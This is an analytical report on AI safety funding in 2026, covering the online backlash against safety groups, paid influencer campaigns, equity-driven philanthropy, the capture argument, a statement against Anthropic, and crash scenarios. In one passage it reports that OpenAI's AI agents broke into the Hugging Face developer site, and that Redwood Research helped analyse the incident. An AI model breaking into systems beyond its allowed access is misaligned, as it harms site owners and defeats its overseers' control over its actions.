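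On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X, warning that AI could end humanity. The posts had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Accounts on the tech right soon began attacking Coxon, AI safety organisations and their donors.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who was driving these attacks. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the same story. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the research group METR, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. None of these arguments was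 new, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

Johnston concluded that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had produced or amplified much of the criticism. These accounts included those of Leading the Future, its backer Andreessen Horowitz and two anti-regulation groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found frequent critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

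This is good evidence that industry-linked accounts took part, but it can't show what share of the criticism came from them. Searching for particular phrases finds the people who use them, and Johnston concentrated on the accounts that promoted the story most. To estimate that share, he would have needed a random sample of all posts about AI safety from those weeks. The sudden rise isn't proof of coordination either, since thousands of people who had never spoken to one another were reacting to the same news.

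Johnston also has an interest in the result. He runs the Midas Project, which campaigns for scrutiny of AI companies, and later signed a statement against Anthropic. But he conceded that AI safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

A second investigation has firmer evidence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that, over more than a year, more than 80 influencers on X endorsed and linked to a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Repeated links to the same articles are harder to explain as coincidence than a burst of anger after a viral post. The influencers were probably paid through a marketing company called Urban Legend. One labelled a post as an advert and named Build American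 AI, the 501(c)(4) in the Leading the Future network. Most of the others disclosed nothing, so their payment is inferred.

The critics published their own investigations in the same weeks. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a cycle in which AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and public fear gives the testers more power. Parts of this are accurate. For instance, Coefficient Giving and FLI have both funded the Tarbell Center.

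Much of the evidence, however, is about people's backgrounds. The foundation objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that one adviser to an OpenAI programme once proposed restrictions on Donald Trump's Facebook account. Neither fact is relevant to whether METR measures AI models correctly. The foundation was already campaigning against what it calls the censorship industry, and it treats AI safety as part of the same problem. Its case would be much stronger if it had found a test result that METR exaggerated or suppressed to please a donor.

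Coxon's resignation may also have done more for public attention than any paid campaign. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI's salience rose more in one week than in the previous year. AI's sharp rise on Navigator Research's list of issues came at about the same time. If one unpaid post contributed much of that rise, critics are wrong to attribute public fear of AI to donors' spending.

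### How a company's value turns into grants

Most of the money that critics traced before 2026 came from Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency. AI companies are becoming a larger source, through their employees' shares, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, and donors' own investments.

Employees typically receive shares as part of their pay and have to stay for a set period before they own them. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, employees can sell their shares there, usually after a few months' delay. They can then give away cash, donate shares directly, or put shares in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for passing the money on. An AI safety organisation receives a grant only after the donor or an adviser has chosen it.

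Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how slowly wealth from an AI company can become available for donations. The company and its shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026). Existing shareholders sold only about 23.65 million of those shares, or 2.4 per cent, for about $2 billion, and the rest of the money went to Anthropic. The listing therefore produced little cash for donations at first, but it valued the company at $1.5 trillion and gave employees a way to sell later.

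Donations from AI company wealth could eventually far exceed the field's current budget. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Forbes estimated early in 2026 that each owned about 1.8 per cent of the company. At that percentage, each stake was worth $27 billion at the listing price, and 80 per cent of all seven comes to about $151 billion. That is more than 80 times what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. But the pledges aren't legally binding, new share issues have probably reduced the founders' percentages, and much of the money will go to other causes.

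The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it doesn't need to wait for employees to decide. Manifund cites a report that by late September the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion within a year counts approved grants, not money paid out.

Donors' investments are the hardest of these sources to measure. Bass (2026), a critic who called for a congressional investigation, claimed that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that these shares made up most of its portfolio. Nobody has independently confirmed these figures, though a fifteenfold rise is plausible given how fast Anthropic had grown.

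Bass then claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", which doesn't follow from the figures even if they are right. A donor's profit on Anthropic shares isn't a payment from Anthropic, and METR's best-known large gift came from the Audacious Project's donors. METR's need for access to companies' models is a more direct reason to question its independence.

### The forecast of $40 billion a year

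In an interview, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said he expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) traces this figure to an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger's figure assumes that both listings happen and that donors spend a tenth of those assets every year.

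Even $40 billion would be only about 6 per cent of US charitable giving, which reached $617.2 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). How quickly donors spend and how much they give to other causes matter more for AI safety. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year but sets no minimum for donor-advised funds. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, the consultancy Geneva Global expects the new donors to end up "closer to the floor than the ceiling".

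| Share of the $370bn spent each year | New giving to all causes | AI safety's part if it gets 5% | AI safety's part if it gets 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $18.5bn | $0.9bn | $1.9bn |
| 10% | $37bn | $1.9bn | $3.7bn |

AI safety funders expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Doubling that would take a twentieth of the new money if donors spend it at Berger's rate, or a tenth if they spend it at the legal minimum for foundations. Neither share seems far-fetched for donors who work on AI, but many of them care about other causes. Staff at OpenAI and other AI companies have already shown an interest in farm animals. Fortune reported that one offer to match $250,000 in donations for farm animal welfare ran out in less than two days, and that the campaign raised $2.3 million.

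People in the field also remember how quickly expected money can vanish. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) mentioned the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. An organisation that hires staff in 2027 because an AI company employee has promised to donate shares would be taking the same kind of risk as a group that relied on the FTX Future Fund.

The size of the windfall also worries people who don't object to AI safety. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a July debate between Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, about what such giving means for democracy. Berger told Smith that philanthropists should support causes with a strong ethical argument that voters may not back. AI safety fit that description well ten years ago, when, as Berger recalls, people found it weird, but it fits less well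 now that two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI. Donors no longer have to sustain an unpopular cause, but they can influence which version of AI safety has paid staff to write bills.

### The capture argument

The worry within the field is an argument with four links:

1. People who are concerned about AI take jobs at AI companies.
2. The companies' shares make them rich.
3. They give much of their wealth to AI safety organisations.
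4. Those organisations avoid criticising the companies.

Donations can favour a company's interests without anyone being dishonest or making a threat. Suppose 1,000 Anthropic employees each choose a charity they sincerely admire. If most of them believe that a careful company should stay at the front of the AI race, groups that test and improve AI models will grow much faster than groups that want to stop the race. Anthropic would benefit even though no employee had intended to protect it. The donations would have selected which groups grew, and those groups could truthfully say that no donor had ever interfered with their work.

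Concern about AI leads some people to work at AI companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and presented their new company as a safer developer. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for tools to slow AI development. Some employees may have become worried only after joining, but the argument works equally well either way.

Shares have also made many of these people rich, though wealth doesn't always keep them quiet. Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which counters the charge that he was advertising the company's power. His case also illustrates the incentive that the capture argument describes, because leaving would have been expensive for most employees in his position. We can infer little from his case about the colleagues who kept their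 shares.

The share of AI safety money that already comes from AI companies depends on what one counts. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is about 14 per cent of the 2026 total. If Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes now consist largely of AI shares, as Austin Chen of Manifund suspects, the share is well over half. But both men were funding AI safety long before those shares were worth much, so their concern about AI came before their wealth from it, the reverse of the third link. Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, according to Stanford PACS, about a fifth of what it gave to all causes. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, while Berger insists it is "not the Anthropic Foundation" and describes Anthropic's donors as a collection of individuals.

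There is least evidence for the claim that gifts discourage criticism. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a page by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, supports the claim by arguing that AI companies have reasons to downplay risks and to prefer solutions that help their finances. It also argues that researchers outside the companies may be more comfortable disagreeing with them. The fund was using these arguments to ask for donations, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

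The same page points to a subtler effect on the choice of research methods. The companies' joint AI Safety Fund, for example, paid mainly for attempts to make models misbehave and tests of dangerous abilities. According to the page, companies neglected theory and small-scale work on how models function. But evaluations and benchmarks also dominated Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024, when little of its money came from AI companies. The field may therefore do many evaluations simply because its funders like them, whether or not their money comes from AI companies.

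Some AI-linked money directly funds scrutiny of AI companies. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections that leading AI companies would carry out on one another under independent supervision. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse how its AI agents had broken into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, and Berger thinks such outside expertise would not exist without philanthropy. Redwood's inquiry is a weak test of whether donors' interests influence such work, because it concerned OpenAI, and a donor with a large stake in Anthropic might not mind bad news about Anthropic's main rival.

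### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, nearly 90 people declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, CAIS organised the statement. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes CAIS as having "joined" the coalition, although the group's email addresses appear on the statement's website. CAIS itself charged that Anthropic had advertised self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic has defended the change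 to its promises by arguing that a company that stopped alone would only let less careful rivals move ahead.

Leaders of several AI safety organisations signed, and some of them had a good deal to lose:

| Signatory | Organisation | Possible financial reason for silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution | $160m from Coefficient, whose main donor reportedly holds Anthropic shares |
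| Nate Soares | MIRI | $10m from Dustin Moskovitz |
| Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre | FLI | Jaan Tallinn, who has invested in AI companies, sits on its board |
| Jon Warnow | Humans in Control | It accepts gifts from AI companies' employees |
| Dan Hendrycks | CAIS | It could lose future gifts from Anthropic's staff |

The most striking signatory is Irving, who put his name to a harsh attack on a company in which Coefficient's main donor probably had a stake, even though his organisation had a grant from Coefficient. This money therefore doesn't silence everyone who takes it. However, Coefficient had already committed the $160 million, so Irving was risking only a future grant.

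No leader of METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI or FAR.AI was among the signatories on the website. Most of the organisations whose leaders did sign, such as PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI, had already called for a halt to the most advanced AI and had little to do with Anthropic. The leaders who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, never received an invitation, or thought that people who measure AI models should stay out of such disputes. They may also have worried about donors or about access to Anthropic's models. The capture argument is mainly about groups like these, whose work the companies want, but outsiders can't tell from their silence why they didn't sign.

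The other signatories had varied motives. Igor Babuschkin co-founded one rival AI company and runs another, and Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Some presumably objected more to Anthropic's hypocrisy or lobbying than to its technology.

The statement doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, and investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as it was offering, according to 凤凰网. The company set its final, higher price on the day the statement appeared, too late for the signatories to influence it.

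Researchers could test for capture more directly by comparing how the same organisation treats different companies before and after a gift. Suppose a group publishes ten critical reports on Anthropic and ten on OpenAI in the three years before it receives a large gift of Anthropic shares. In the three years afterwards, it publishes ten on OpenAI but only four on Anthropic. Anthropic might have improved, but the gift would be the likelier explanation if groups without such gifts published as many critical reports on Anthropic as before.

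### What independence policies leave open

Some funders have adopted rules to prevent these conflicts. Astralis Foundation has the strictest rules. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funds.

Astralis's rule is clear, but it excludes people by where they work rather than what they own. It doesn't cover an investor with half of their fortune in Anthropic shares, or a researcher who left OpenAI last year with a valuable stake. It also can't control where the organisations Astralis funds get the rest of their income. A group could receive a tenth of its budget from Astralis and depend on Anthropic's staff for the rest.

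Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity, but it doesn't want a financial interest in firms that its policy grants could affect. In October 2026, it announced that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in these companies and would donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The foundation will gain if the companies prosper, but it has no say in AI policy. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

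This removes one conflict, but it applies to investments that Coefficient makes as part of its giving, so it may not cover Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna bought earlier. Coefficient also advises other donors, some of whom may work for Anthropic, and its staff could favour projects that appeal to those donors. "By default" also allows exceptions, which outsiders could judge only if Coefficient published them.

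Recipients can find it hard to refuse AI-company money even if they want to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that combines contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. The project doesn't publish how much each one gave, so a researcher who wins a grant can't tell whose money they are spending. Companies also give things other than money. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and few charities could buy that much.

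Rules about donations also don't cover career moves. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient for the OpenAI Foundation, and Michael Belinsky, the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, joined it in July 2026. Neither hire was improper, but a grantmaker who hopes to work for an AI company or its foundation has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

If every AI safety organisation adopted Astralis's rule and refused this money, the field would give up what may soon be its largest source of income, and the employees who most want to restrain their own companies would have no safety organisation to give to. Organisations would lose less if they limited the share of their income that comes from any one company's staff and shareholders. With a limit of 20 per cent, an organisation that lost all of one company's donors after publishing a critical report would still have at least four-fifths of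 its income.

### What a fall in AI valuations would do

TNW described outside scrutiny of advanced AI as becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations, meaning that funding for it rises and falls with their share prices. We can estimate how serious this dependence is by considering the crash Chen asked about, in which the leading companies lose about 80 per cent of their value.

If each funder cut its giving in proportion to its loss of wealth, one with half of its wealth in AI companies would cut its budget by 40 per cent, because it would lose 80 per cent of that half. The budgets below are the ones Manifund expected for 2026. The shares of wealth in AI companies are guesses, except for the OpenAI Foundation's, because the other funders don't publish theirs.

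| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Assumed share of wealth in AI companies | Giving after an 80% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000m | 50% | $600m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 100% | $50m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64m | 50% | $38m |
| Lightcone Commons | $45m | 50% | $27m |
| Astralis Foundation | $100m | 0% | $100m |
| All others | $393m | 25% | $314m |
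| Total | $1,852m | | $1,130m |

The field would lose 39 per cent of its funding, but would still have twice as much as in 2025. Most of the uncertainty is about how much of the wealth of Coefficient's donors is in AI companies. If the share is 20 per cent, total funding would fall by 26 per cent, and if it is 80 per cent, total funding would fall by 52 per cent.

A real crash could be worse than this, because it would probably lower the price of other technology shares, including the Meta shares behind much of Moskovitz's fortune. Astralis's donors would probably lose some money too. But rich donors can give away a larger fraction of what they have left. Good Ventures could keep its giving at the same level for years if it thought the work was urgent.

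The cuts would first hit organisations that needed a renewal in the year of the crash, along with the new groups that Coefficient hopes to start through Project Tailwind. Redwood Research and Epoch AI would be better protected because they have commitments that last two or three years, as would MIRI, which has reserves. The cuts would barely affect PauseAI's volunteer chapters.

The AI industry's political spending would shrink too, since Leading the Future's main donors also have money in AI companies. Safety groups could have less money but also face weaker opposition.

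The AI safety field's own success could also cause a crash. If governments agreed to the worldwide shutdown that MIRI wants, shares in the leading AI companies would lose much of their value, and so would the fortunes that now fund AI safety. Donors who hold those shares would become much poorer if MIRI succeeded, but Moskovitz still gave it $10 million.
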